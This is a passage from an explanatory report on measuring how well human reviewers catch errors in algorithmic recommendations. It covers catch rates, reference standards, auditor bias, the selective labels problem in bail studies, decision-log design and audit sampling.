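*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives formulas for measuring dominance with odds ratios. The ratio for automation bias is the odds that a case ends in detrimental over-reliance divided by the odds that it ends in beneficial self-reliance. If 100 of 10,000 cases end the first way and 150 the second, the ratio is (100/9,900) / (150/9,850), or 0.66. A value above 1 would mean that reviewers gave up right answers more often than they kept them. The ratio for aversion to the machine compares cases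 in which reviewers rejected help they needed with cases in which they accepted it. With 300 of the former and 900 of the latter, it is (300/9,700) / (900/9,100), or 0.31. A value below 1 means that reviewers mostly accepted the machine's help when they needed it.

These ratios contain almost the same information as the two reliance measures. When disagreements are a small part of all cases, the automation-bias ratio is close to the number of right answers given up divided by the number kept, here 100/150, or 0.67. An organisation that has recorded first answers can use either pair, and percentages are easier to explain.

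Researchers have mostly used both approaches to test whether explanations help. Casolin and colleagues report that in the experiment by Schemmer's group, explanations that highlighted important features raised relative AI reliance but made no significant difference to relative self-reliance. Cabitza's group found more negative dominance with explanations than without. Casolin and colleagues then compared several styles of explanation with 274 participants. None improved any form of reliance over advice without an explanation. Participants accepted wrong advice more often when explanations contained examples, although the examples seemed to make the system easier to understand. So far, explanations seem to help people accept right advice more than they help people reject wrong advice.

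### What researchers report

Raees and Papangelis counted the measures used in the 22 experiments they reviewed. The most common was the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 studies reported. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported under-reliance, and eight reported how often people agreed with the machine.

The review also sorts the studies by approach. Ten took what it calls the traditional view, measuring only whether people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, which corresponds to the catch rate and the false override rate. Another ten followed Schemmer's group, and two followed Cabitza's. Of the 13 studies that reported over-reliance, five did not report under-reliance, so it is harder to judge whether people in those five who accepted less wrong advice had simply begun to reject more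 advice, right or wrong.

Researchers calculate "over-reliance" in different ways. Traditionally, it is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, which is 250/400, or 62.5%, in the worked example. A formula in the review's appendix instead divides the number of right answers that people gave up by the number of cases of initial disagreement, which gives 100/1,450, or 6.9%, in the same example.

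Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people, mostly crowd workers hired online, and seven studies simulated the AI system. The measures can be used with anyone, but the values in these studies are probably a poor guide to how experienced radiologists or child-welfare workers would perform.

### When does review remove more errors than it adds?

Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce errors. At its most demanding, they write, effective oversight reduces the risks from human intervention as well as those from the machine. The arithmetic for this is short. With two possible answers, reviewers remove *c·e·N* errors and add *f·(1 − e)·N*, so review reduces the number of errors only if

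*c·e > f·(1 − e)*

For review to improve accuracy, the catch rate must be more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times the false override rate, where *e* is the machine's error rate. That multiple is 3 when the machine is wrong in 25% of cases, 24 at 4% and 99 at 1%. If there are more than two possible answers, the correction rate replaces the catch rate in this condition. With only two, the condition is equivalent to an override precision above 50%.

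The used-car participants needed a factor of 3 and managed about 1.4, so they would have done better to accept all the advice. The experts in *EduPanel* rejected 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs, a factor of 4.4. Even if every rejection of an error led to the right answer, they would reduce errors only when the AI was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. The reviewers in the worked example caught 150 errors but changed 300 right recommendations to wrong ones, leaving 550 final errors instead of 400, even though their relative self-reliance of 60% and relative AI reliance of 75% might look respectable.

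Reviewers who pass the test can start to fail it when the machine improves. Team A reduces total errors as long as the machine is wrong in more than 2.3% of cases. At 2%, with the same rates, it would remove 160 errors and add 184, so there would be fewer errors without the reviewers.

This doesn't yet mean that the organisation should end the review, because the two kinds of error may not be equally bad. Let *M* be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, *F* the cost of overriding a right one and *R* the cost of reviewing one case. If every catch leads to the right answer, review pays off when

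*c·e·M > f·(1 − e)·F + R*

Suppose a machine calls 10,000 scans clear, but 100 of them show a tumour. Reviewers catch 40 of the 100 and send 297 of the 9,900 healthy patients for needless tests. If both kinds of error count equally, the review adds 297 errors and removes only 40. But if a missed tumour costs 50 times as much as a needless test, the 40 catches save the cost of 2,000 needless tests, for a gain of 1,703 before the cost of the review. Spread over 10,000 scans, that gain makes the review worthwhile if checking each scan costs less than about 17% of the cost of a needless test.

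These consequences apply only to scans that the machine has called clear. When the machine reports a tumour, overriding a right recommendation causes a missed tumour, and accepting a wrong one leads to a needless test. An organisation should therefore do this calculation separately for each type of recommendation. The best threshold may differ too. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that a person working with an alarm system should use different thresholds depending on whether the system has raised an alert.

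*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, on d′ and on the ratio of costs and benefits. For overrides, with two possible answers, this works out as

*t = d′/2 + ln[(1 − e)·F / (e·M)] / d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For Team A, equal costs give a threshold of about 2.5, which is why its final errors fell when it overrode less readily. Its actual threshold of 2.08 would be the best choice if accepting a wrong recommendation cost about four times as much as overriding a right one. In terms of a single case, the reviewer should override when she thinks the probability that the machine is wrong exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). With equal costs that is 50%, and for the scans it is about 2%.

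The reviewer may not weigh these errors as the organisation does. Casolin and colleagues describe work by Vasconcelos and others, who treat checking an AI's answer as a choice that people make when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. In five studies, people accepted wrong advice less often when the explanations were easier to understand, and they used the explanations more often when good performance earned them more. Missing a tumour may be 50 times as bad for the hospital and the patient as ordering a needless test, but a reviewer who gains nothing by finding the tumour still has to do the extra work.

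## How can anyone establish that the machine was wrong?

Calculating the catch rate, the false override rate and override precision requires sorting the machine's recommendations into right and wrong. The procedure for doing this is called the reference standard. An organisation's four main options are to have experts judge the case again, wait to see what happens, count successful appeals, or recalculate scores that the system may have displayed wrongly. These methods find different errors, so the same reviewers can have a different catch rate under each.

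### What each standard finds and misses

In blind expert adjudication, specialists decide the case from the original file without knowing what the machine recommended or what the reviewer decided. If their answer differs from the recommendation, the recommendation counts as wrong. This method finds errors that a careful person could have found in the file, whether the reviewer accepted or overrode the recommendation. It misses errors that come from a wrong or incomplete file, and errors that the experts would make too. For example, a program that learned from radiologists' past readings may well repeat their mistakes. Experts also disagree with each other. A majority vote can settle these disagreements, but if many cases split the panel, reporting the catch rate both with and without those cases would be more honest.

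Later outcomes can reveal errors that nobody could have seen in the file, such as a missed tumour that only becomes visible a year after the scan. But the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. The recorded outcome may also be a poor stand-in for the real one. Bail researchers usually count new arrests, although some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrested people have committed no crime. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that many of researchers' common assumptions about such stand-ins are unlikely to hold in practice.

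Successful appeals reveal only the errors that hurt someone who noticed, objected and won. If a benefits office had Team A's figures, its reviewers would catch 320 of 400 wrong recommendations and accept the other 80. If half of those 80 wrongly refused someone a benefit, 40 people would have grounds to appeal. If one in ten appealed and three-quarters of those won, the office would learn of three errors. It wouldn't hear from people who wrongly received money, and nobody would appeal over the 320 errors that reviewers caught, because those decisions came out right. The office therefore couldn't calculate a catch rate from appeals. Some appeals also succeed because of documents that nobody had at the time, so the original recommendation may have been reasonable.

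Recalculating a score requires no experts or waiting, and it finds faults in the software or its inputs, like the one in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. However, it misses every case in which the program worked as designed and was still wrong about the family. It can also mark a displayed score as wrong when, by luck, it was closer to the truth than the correct calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that case records also change. A different person may be listed as the perpetrator by the time someone recalculates the score, so the two scores can differ even if the original calculation was sound. They expected these changes to matter less than the software fault, and an organisation can avoid the problem by saving the inputs when the decision is made.

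### Forecasts and policy disagreements

A scan either shows a fracture or doesn't, and in principle someone could check the same day. A forecast is harder to judge, because a sound recommendation can still have a bad outcome.

Suppose a machine recommends releasing 1,000 defendants before trial, and we call a recommendation wrong if the defendant would offend once released. If 800 defendants each have a 5% chance of offending and 200 each have a 30% chance, we would expect 100 wrong recommendations. An excellent judge who can tell the two groups apart might detain all 200 high-risk defendants. She would then expect to catch 60 of the 100 errors, a catch rate of 60%, while overriding 140 of the 900 correct recommendations. Nobody with the same information could expect to catch more errors without overriding more correct recommendations. If all 1,000 defendants had the same 10% risk, even a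 perfect judge could do no better than choosing at random.

A low catch rate measured against outcomes may therefore only mean that the future was hard to predict. For forecasts, it often makes more sense to ask whether the evidence available at the time justified the recommendation. A single outcome can't answer that, but many outcomes can show whether the machine's probabilities are right on average, a property called calibration. If a calibrated tool gives a group of defendants a 10% risk of reoffending, about 10% of them will reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, note that very few validation studies report calibration. Even a calibrated tool can overlook something important in a particular file, so auditors would still need to examine individual cases to find the errors that reviewers should have caught.

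Some overrides have nothing to do with the machine's accuracy. A judge may agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of offending and still think that this is too low to justify jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models advice to a person who may know things that the algorithm doesn't and may also have different goals from its designer. Only the extra knowledge gives her a way to correct the machine's estimate.

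To separate machine errors from disagreements with the organisation's rule, an auditor can ask whether the estimate was reasonable and whether the rule, applied to that estimate, led to the recommendation. If both answers are yes, the judge who releases the defendant against the recommendation has made a false override under that rule. But training her to read files more carefully wouldn't change her decision, because she disagrees with the rule.

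### How auditors' mistakes distort the catch rate

Even a good reference standard contains some mistakes, and a few are enough to distort the measured catch rate badly. Team A's reviewers caught 320 wrong recommendations and accepted 80, so their true catch rate is 80%. They also accepted 9,420 correct recommendations. If auditors wrongly mark 1% of those as errors, they add about 94 false misses to the 80 real ones, and the measured catch rate falls to 320 / (320 + 174), or about 65%.

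This happens because there are so many correct recommendations to misjudge. Let *s* be the share of wrong recommendations that auditors recognise as wrong, and *a* the share of right ones that they mark as wrong. If both shares are the same for accepted and overridden cases, then

*measured catch rate = (s·e·c + a·(1 − e)·f) / (s·e + a·(1 − e))*

The measured catch rate is a weighted average of the true catch rate and the false override rate. The more false alarms the auditors raise, the closer it moves to the false override rate. If Team A's machine were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewers and auditors would produce a measured catch rate of about 41%. A manager who compared that with last year's 65% would think the reviewers had become much worse, even though only the machine had changed.

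If auditors raise no false alarms (*a* = 0), *s* cancels out of the formula. Auditors who overlook a fifth of all errors at random would therefore underestimate the machine's error rate but still get the catch rate right. In practice, auditors probably overlook many of the same errors as the reviewers, since those errors are hard to spot. That makes the reviewers look better than they are.

An organisation that knows its auditors' false-alarm rate can subtract the false alarms, but it has to know the rate quite precisely. With 174 reported misses in 9,500 accepted cases, using the correct false-alarm rate of 1% gives the true catch rate of 80%. Assuming a rate of 0.5% would give 72%, and assuming 1.5% would give 91%.

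Having a second auditor review the 174 cases is usually easier. If her mistakes are independent of the first auditor's and equally rare, about one of the 94 false misses will remain. She shouldn't know what the first auditor concluded, so it helps to mix in some cases that the first auditor passed. But if the cases are ambiguous, both auditors may make the same mistake.

### Why auditors should work blind

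Auditors who can see the machine's answer may lean towards it, as reviewers do. They are then most likely to miss the plausible errors that reviewers also accepted. If they can see the reviewer's decision, they may assume the reviewer had a good reason to override, or go easy on a colleague. The table shows how this could change Team A's figures. The first two rows repeat the cases above, and the others are illustrations rather than measurements.

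| What the auditors do | Errors found among overrides | Errors found among acceptances | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every case correctly | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Mark 1% of correct acceptances as errors | 320 | 174 | 65% |
| See the machine's answer and drift towards it | 300 | 40 | 88% |
| Excuse half of the 180 false overrides | 410 | 80 | 84% |
| Always side with the reviewer | 500 | 0 | 100% |

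The bias can also go the other way. An auditor whose job is to find careless reviewers may examine accepted cases more suspiciously than overridden ones, and raise more false alarms there.

The auditor should see a copy of the patient's file as it stood just before the decision. Hiding two fields on a screen may not be enough. If a reviewer overrode the machine's "clear" verdict and ordered a biopsy, the file now contains the result, and any auditor who opens it can guess what happened.

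A blind auditor may overlook something that the machine correctly found and then count the machine as wrong. One remedy is for the auditor to write down an answer before seeing the machine's and send any disagreement to a panel, which sees both answers without knowing which came from the machine. The panel can correct cases in which the auditor wrongly faulted the machine, but it never sees cases in which the auditor and the machine made the same mistake.

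### Bail and the problem of selective labels

Courts could check whether defendants offended instead of relying on auditors, but only for the defendants they released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label".

A recommendation to release is wrong, in hindsight, if the defendant would have offended or missed court after release. A recommendation to detain is wrong if the defendant would have done neither. There are four combinations:

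| Machine recommends | Judge decides | Outcome observed? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes | – |
| Release | Detain | No | Whether the override caught an error |
| Detain | Release | Yes | – |
| Detain | Detain | No | Whether the judge accepted an error |

When the machine recommends release, the court can count only the errors that judges accepted, and when it recommends detention, only the errors they caught. The court therefore always lacks one of the two numbers needed to calculate the catch rate.

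Researchers can't simply use the released defendants to represent the detained ones, because judges chose whom to release. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges released 54% of the defendants whom an algorithm recommended detaining. Those they released had fewer prior arrests and convictions than those they detained.

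The same data show why overrides can look better in hindsight than they were. Judging by the misconduct rates in the paper, roughly 70% of the defendants released against the algorithm's advice neither missed court nor were arrested again, so those overrides look like successful corrections. Because most defendants behave well even in the high-risk group, a judge who released some of that group at random would also look right most of the time.

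### How the bail study compares judges with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues had records of 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A score of 6 for a new arrest always produced a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations and 12% of recommendations to release.

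The method relies on the court's rota. Judges took turns on shifts that ran day and night, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges to defendants was close to random. After allowing for the shift, each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge's released defendants misbehaved more often than another's, the difference probably came from whom she chose to release.

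The next step is to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions. If a judge released everyone whose risk score was below some cutoff, we could observe the whole group's misconduct rate. Most judges released somewhat fewer, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against her release rate, fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The resulting estimate of the misconduct rate was 14.7% for the full set of defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

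Extending a line beyond the data can give badly wrong results, as it did for Wallace's voters, but there is more reason to trust it here. The judges saw similar defendants because of the rota, and many judges already released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, so the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data.

The researchers repeated this for a series of cutoffs, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who released 85% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 85% with the lowest scores.

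Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate removes disagreement about how many defendants to release. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them will override some recommendations, but the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases will match the algorithm's at her release rate. If it is higher or lower, she must be ranking defendants differently.

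### What the study found

The judges did worse than the algorithm on average. Their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate. After allowing for noise in individual judges' figures, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

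The last figure is the least certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to well over 90%. It also depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released. That estimate has a standard error of one percentage point and is only slightly below the 15.9% observed among defendants whom judges released. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is better supported, since the 90% estimate has a standard error of about six points.

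These figures measure whether a judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking improved the results on balance, not what share of the algorithm's errors the judge caught. Suppose a judge detains 20 people whom the algorithm would release, ten of whom would have offended, and releases 20 others whom it would detain, ten of whom then offend. Of these 40 departures, 20 correct an error by the algorithm and 20 create a new one. She releases as many people who offend as the algorithm would, so her misconduct rate is the same as that of a judge who followed its ranking throughout and caught none of its errors. The comparison also moves the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge, so it doesn't test the recommendations the judge actually saw.

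Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, which supports the earlier point that an override rate is a poor measure of skill. They also used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but seemed to differ in how they used the rest of the file. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants with an out-of-state address, although this wasn't very predictive of misconduct. They were also more lenient when the file noted aggravating factors, even though these did predict misconduct. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but of the several personal characteristics tested, this was the only one with a statistically significant link to performance, so the result could easily be due to chance.

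The "high-skill" group also probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm, because the researchers put a judge in that group if the estimated probability that she did worse was below 90%. Comparing judges' earlier and later cases gives better evidence that skill differs between judges. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

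### Assumptions and checks

Besides the near-random assignment of cases, the results depend on two main assumptions. The extended lines must give roughly the right misconduct rates, and the judges must be trying to release people while keeping misconduct low, which is what the study measures.

To test the first assumption, Angelova and colleagues tried curved lines and left out the adjustment for shifts, and got similar results. They also extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumed the best and worst for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. That result depends on the near-random assignment. Without it, assuming the best and worst about every detained defendant only narrows the share of judges who did worse to between 0% and 98%.

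The second assumption is more plausible here than in most courts, because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But the judges might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they split the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, the share never fell below 74%. They also checked whether judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness, and found that the more accurate judges tended to be fairer as well.

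These checks make it unlikely that the main result comes from one arbitrary choice, but they can't rule out every private motive a judge might have, such as mercy towards a sick defendant in any of these groups. The setting was also unusual because judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants properly may have more useful information to add.

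The version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* published in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main results of 90% and 10%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that 62 judges is a small sample and treat the evidence about how the better judges use extra information as suggestive.

### Later methods

Some methods fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained and released defendants with the same recorded characteristics would have behaved alike. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates by using a version of this assumption and requiring that every type of defendant has some chance of release. But judges see things that aren't in the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. When they act on these, the assumption fails, and the paper can give only a range for some measures.

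In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues avoid the assumption by running an experiment. They randomly chose the bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, at which the judge would see a risk assessment and its recommendation. Judges there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

Randomisation lets researchers compare the errors in the two groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings with the assessment and 1,000 without. In the first group, judges give signature bonds to 620 people who then behave well, and in the second, to 600. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would behave well on a signature bond. So judges with the assessment must have imposed needless cash bail on about 20 fewer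 people. Researchers can also count how many people in each group misbehaved after getting a signature bond. Adding the differences in these two kinds of error gives the difference in total errors.

This assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the assessment, and that the assessment in one case doesn't affect decisions in later ones. The second assumption could fail if judges learn from the assessments, so the researchers made it more credible by limiting the data to first arrests.

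In the 1,891 cases analysed, seeing the assessment made judges agree with its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often but didn't measurably change how many errors they made. Because the algorithm never decided a case, the researchers could only put limits on how it would have done alone. Those limits were still narrow enough to show that it would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

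That seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study, in which the algorithm beat most judges. The two studies looked at different tools in different courts, but their methods of comparison may partly explain the conflict. The Dane County recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues counted each needless cash bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to match each judge's release rate, so their comparison tested how well it ranked defendants and wouldn't have penalized it for recommending bail too often.

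Randomly hiding recommendations could also help measure deference. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides decisions into four classes, based on whether they would match the recommendation if the person saw it and whether they would match if she didn't. A "yielding" decision matches only if she sees it, and a "contrarian" one matches only if she doesn't. Decisions in the other two classes either match in both cases or match in neither. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the recommendation, but averages over many cases can give some information about how common each class is.

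Suppose an audit finds the wrong recommendations in a task with two possible answers. Reviewers who couldn't see the recommendations gave the same wrong answers 37.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for reviewers who could. If there are no contrarian decisions, an assumption McLaughlin and Spiess also make in their model, reviewers yielded to the machine in 25% of these cases. The organisation can calculate this without asking reviewers for a provisional answer first, but it still needs a reference standard to identify the wrong recommendations.

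## What can be computed from decision logs?

An organisation's decision log records each recommendation and what the reviewer did with it. Auditors need this record to judge whether the recommendations were right. The log alone gives the overall override rate. Auditing the overrides also gives override precision, the share of overrides in which the recommendation was wrong. Auditing a random sample of accepted cases as well gives the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overrode.

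### What a log should record

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Copy of the file as it stood before the decision | Lets auditors work from what the reviewer could see |
| Recommendation as displayed | Shows, with the final decision, whether there was an override |
| Model version | Keeps one version's errors apart from the next version's |
| Time of display and time of decision | Shows whether the reviewer saw the recommendation before deciding |
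| Reviewer | Allows comparisons, and corrections for cases handled by the same person |
| Judgement before the advice, if any | Separates deference from missing skill |
| Final decision | Determines, with the recommendation, whether there was an override |
| Edits | Reveals overrides made by rewriting a draft |
| Reason | Separates suspected machine errors from disagreements with policy |
| Later reversals, with name and date | Keeps a supervisor's or tribunal's corrections apart from the reviewer's |
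| Route | Shows whether anyone reviewed the case at all |

Software can fill in most of these fields, but the reviewer has to supply the reason and any earlier judgement. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a design for learning from clinicians' overrides, warns that even ten seconds of form-filling is intolerable for people who handle dozens of recommendations an hour. It proposes letting clinicians accept, modify or reject each recommendation in one or two clicks, while the software saves the recommendation and the action. It advises building this in from the first patient. If only people who override have to give a reason, accepting becomes quicker, so it may be better to ask for reasons in a random share of all cases.

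A log that satisfies a legal checklist may still be useless for measuring overrides. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks logs for the AI system's identity, a link to the model version, a timestamp, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. Those fields alone are not enough to compute even the override rate, because they don't include the reviewer's final decision. The Act's minimum retention period of six months, which *ComplianceAtlas* also checks, is too short if the reference standard is a tumour that becomes visible after a year.

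### How logs go wrong

The most damaging defect in a decision log is losing the machine's original recommendation. Some systems have a single "decision" field, which the machine fills in and the reviewer can change. Changing it overwrites the recommendation, so every override looks like an acceptance in the final record.

Rerunning the cases through the current model doesn't recover the recommendations reviewers saw. Team A's reviewers, for example, caught 320 of 400 wrong recommendations and overrode 180 right ones, for a total of 500 overrides. Suppose a new version of the model corrects 200 of those errors, 160 that reviewers had caught and 40 they had missed. If someone fills in the lost recommendations with the new version's answers, the 160 catches become agreements, and the 40 misses become overrides of correct recommendations because the reviewers had accepted the old, wrong answers.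 The log would then contain 380 overrides instead of 500.

Even rerunning the old version of a tool may not reproduce its original output. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the child-welfare tool's inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the fault afterwards. They could study how workers responded to the wrong scores only because they had the scores that workers saw.

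Decision logs undercount overrides when reviewers correct a draft and then press "approve". If Team A's reviewers had made 100 of their 320 catches this way, the log would contain 400 overrides instead of 500, and the overall override rate would be 4% instead of 5%. Auditors judging the original drafts would find those 100 errors among the apparent acceptances and count them as misses, so the measured catch rate would be 55% (220/400) instead of 80%.

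*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people working with AI agents, would store the original draft, the changes, the result, the reviewer and the reason. It also includes a flag that separates rewording from edits that change the decision, which are the only edits that count as overrides here. The flag can be set incorrectly, so auditors should check a few edits marked as rewording.

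A supervisor's corrections can also look like the reviewer's in the log. Suppose a supervisor fixes 60 of Team A's 80 misses before the decisions take effect, and the log keeps only the last decision and the first reviewer's name. The reviewers then appear to have caught 380 of 400 errors, or 95%. That figure is correct for the whole process, but the reviewers caught only 80%. If a supervisor refuses a justified override, the reviewer's catch disappears from the log and the reviewers' rate looks too low. Recording each person's decision separately solves both problems. Gaube and colleagues suggest documenting who is responsible for what. When they tried this for a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between its two official overseers.

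Some cases are never reviewed by a person. The software may approve them automatically, or a deadline may pass before anyone opens the file. If the log marks these cases as "accepted", any errors the software made in them are counted as errors that reviewers missed. In Allegheny County, the law required investigation of certain calls, such as those alleging sexual abuse, and workers made no decision on calls linked to open investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded both groups, which made up roughly a third of the calls with scores.

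Excluding those cases gives a fair measure of the reviewers, but the organisation also needs to know about errors that never reach them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies systems in which a person checks only selected decisions, and measures the share of all machine errors that go unchecked. If Team A's organisation also approved 5,000 cases automatically and 50 of those were wrong, its reviewers would still catch 80% of the errors they saw, but only 71% of all errors (320 of 450).

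### What each level of data permits

For Team A, the possibilities are:

| Data | What it gives | What remains possible for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and final decisions | Overall override rate: 5% | 0% to 100% |
| The same, plus an audit of all overrides | Override precision: 64% | 3% to 100% |
| The same, plus an audit of a random sample of accepted cases | Estimates of the error base rate, catch rate and false override rate | A range that depends on the size of the sample |

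An organisation that logs only recommendations and decisions can at best narrow the range with an estimate of the machine's error rate, as described earlier.

An audit of the overrides shows that 320 were justified. The catch rate is 320 divided by the total number of errors, which is unknown because nobody has checked the 9,500 accepted cases. The rate could be anywhere from 3% (320/9,820), if all the accepted cases are wrong, to 100%, if none are.

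Hospitals often have this second level of data, because researchers often study why doctors dismiss drug warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed research on how often doctors override such warnings, why, and whether they were right to. One such study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, which is the override precision of those prescribers. We can't calculate a catch rate from this figure, because we would also need to know how many needless warnings doctors obeyed. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* has the same limitation, since it audited 300 overrides and no accepted warnings.

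Using complaints to count the errors that an audit of overrides misses can be worse than having no estimate. In the earlier example of a benefits office, reviewers caught 320 errors and accepted 80, but successful appeals revealed only three of those 80. Dividing 320 by 323 would give a catch rate of 99%, when the actual rate was 80%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises because patients who test positive are much more likely to get the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who have biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.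 But if the biopsied patients represent the rest of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detects only 57% of cancers.

### Estimating the catch rate from an audit

Lawyers face the same task when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a case. They want to know their recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, estimates it by checking a random sample of the documents the search left behind and scaling up. For overrides, the calculation is:

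*estimated catch rate = K / (K + A·w/n)*

Here *K* is the number of justified overrides, *A* is the number of accepted cases, *n* is the number of accepted cases the auditors check, and *w* is the number of checked cases that are wrong.

Suppose Team A's organisation audits all 500 overrides and finds that 320 were justified. It then audits a random sample of 500 of the 9,500 accepted cases and finds four wrong recommendations. Each sampled case stands for 19 accepted cases, so the estimated number of misses is 4 × 19, or 76. The estimated catch rate is 320/396, or about 81%. The estimated error base rate is about 4.0%, and the estimated false override rate is about 1.9%.

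The estimate is close to the true 80%, but four misses aren't many to go on. An exact binomial interval, a standard method for small counts, shows which rates of error among the accepted cases are reasonably compatible with finding four in 500. At 95% confidence, they run from 0.22% to 2.04%, which means between about 21 and 194 misses. The catch rate is therefore somewhere between 62% and 94%. (Since the auditors checked every override, all the sampling uncertainty comes from the accepted cases.)

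The usual formula, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give a range of about 68% to 99%. That is too optimistic here because the formula treats the uncertainty about misses as symmetrical, although the true number of misses can be much higher than the estimate and can't fall below zero. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, 95% intervals based on this formula contained the true recall only 86% of the time. He recommends calculating how plausible each possible number of errors is on either side, then simulating the resulting range of recall.

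The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of his examples, with 100 documents checked on each side, the true recall was 25% but the average estimate was 31%.

All this assumes that the auditors are right, so a second auditor should recheck every reported miss.

The accepted cases chosen for audit must also be a random sample, drawn by software from the complete list. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, explain that the usual correction assumes the checked negatives resemble the unchecked ones. They describe a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had flagged something on his scan, so he can't represent the other 220. They note the recommendation that researchers biopsy a random share of people who test negative.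 An organisation that audits accepted cases only when something looks suspicious also ends up with an unrepresentative sample.

It should also keep the list of sampled cases and each auditor's verdicts. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of failures in AI software, estimated that its first filter had missed about 45 relevant reports, after two people had checked 600 records. Its public data omit the lists of sampled records and the individual verdicts, so outsiders can repeat the arithmetic but not the sampling or the labelling.

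### How many audits are enough?

The number of misses that auditors find matters more than the number of cases they read. In the table, the overrides are the same as before, and auditors are assumed to keep finding wrong recommendations in 0.8% of the accepted cases they read.

| Accepted cases audited | Misses found | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 81% | 62% to 94% |
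| 1,000 | 8 | 81% | 68% to 91% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 81% | 72% to 88% |

Quadrupling the number of audits roughly halves the width of the interval. In a small sample, one more or one fewer miss also changes the estimate considerably. Three misses in 500 would give an estimate of 85%, and five would give 77%. Cronin and Vickers give an example with a larger change, in which finding one missed cancer instead of two raises a scan's estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also criticise a published study that reported that a human papillomavirus test detected 100% of cases. The researchers had found no missed cases among the patients they checked, but a single one would have cut the figure to 70%.

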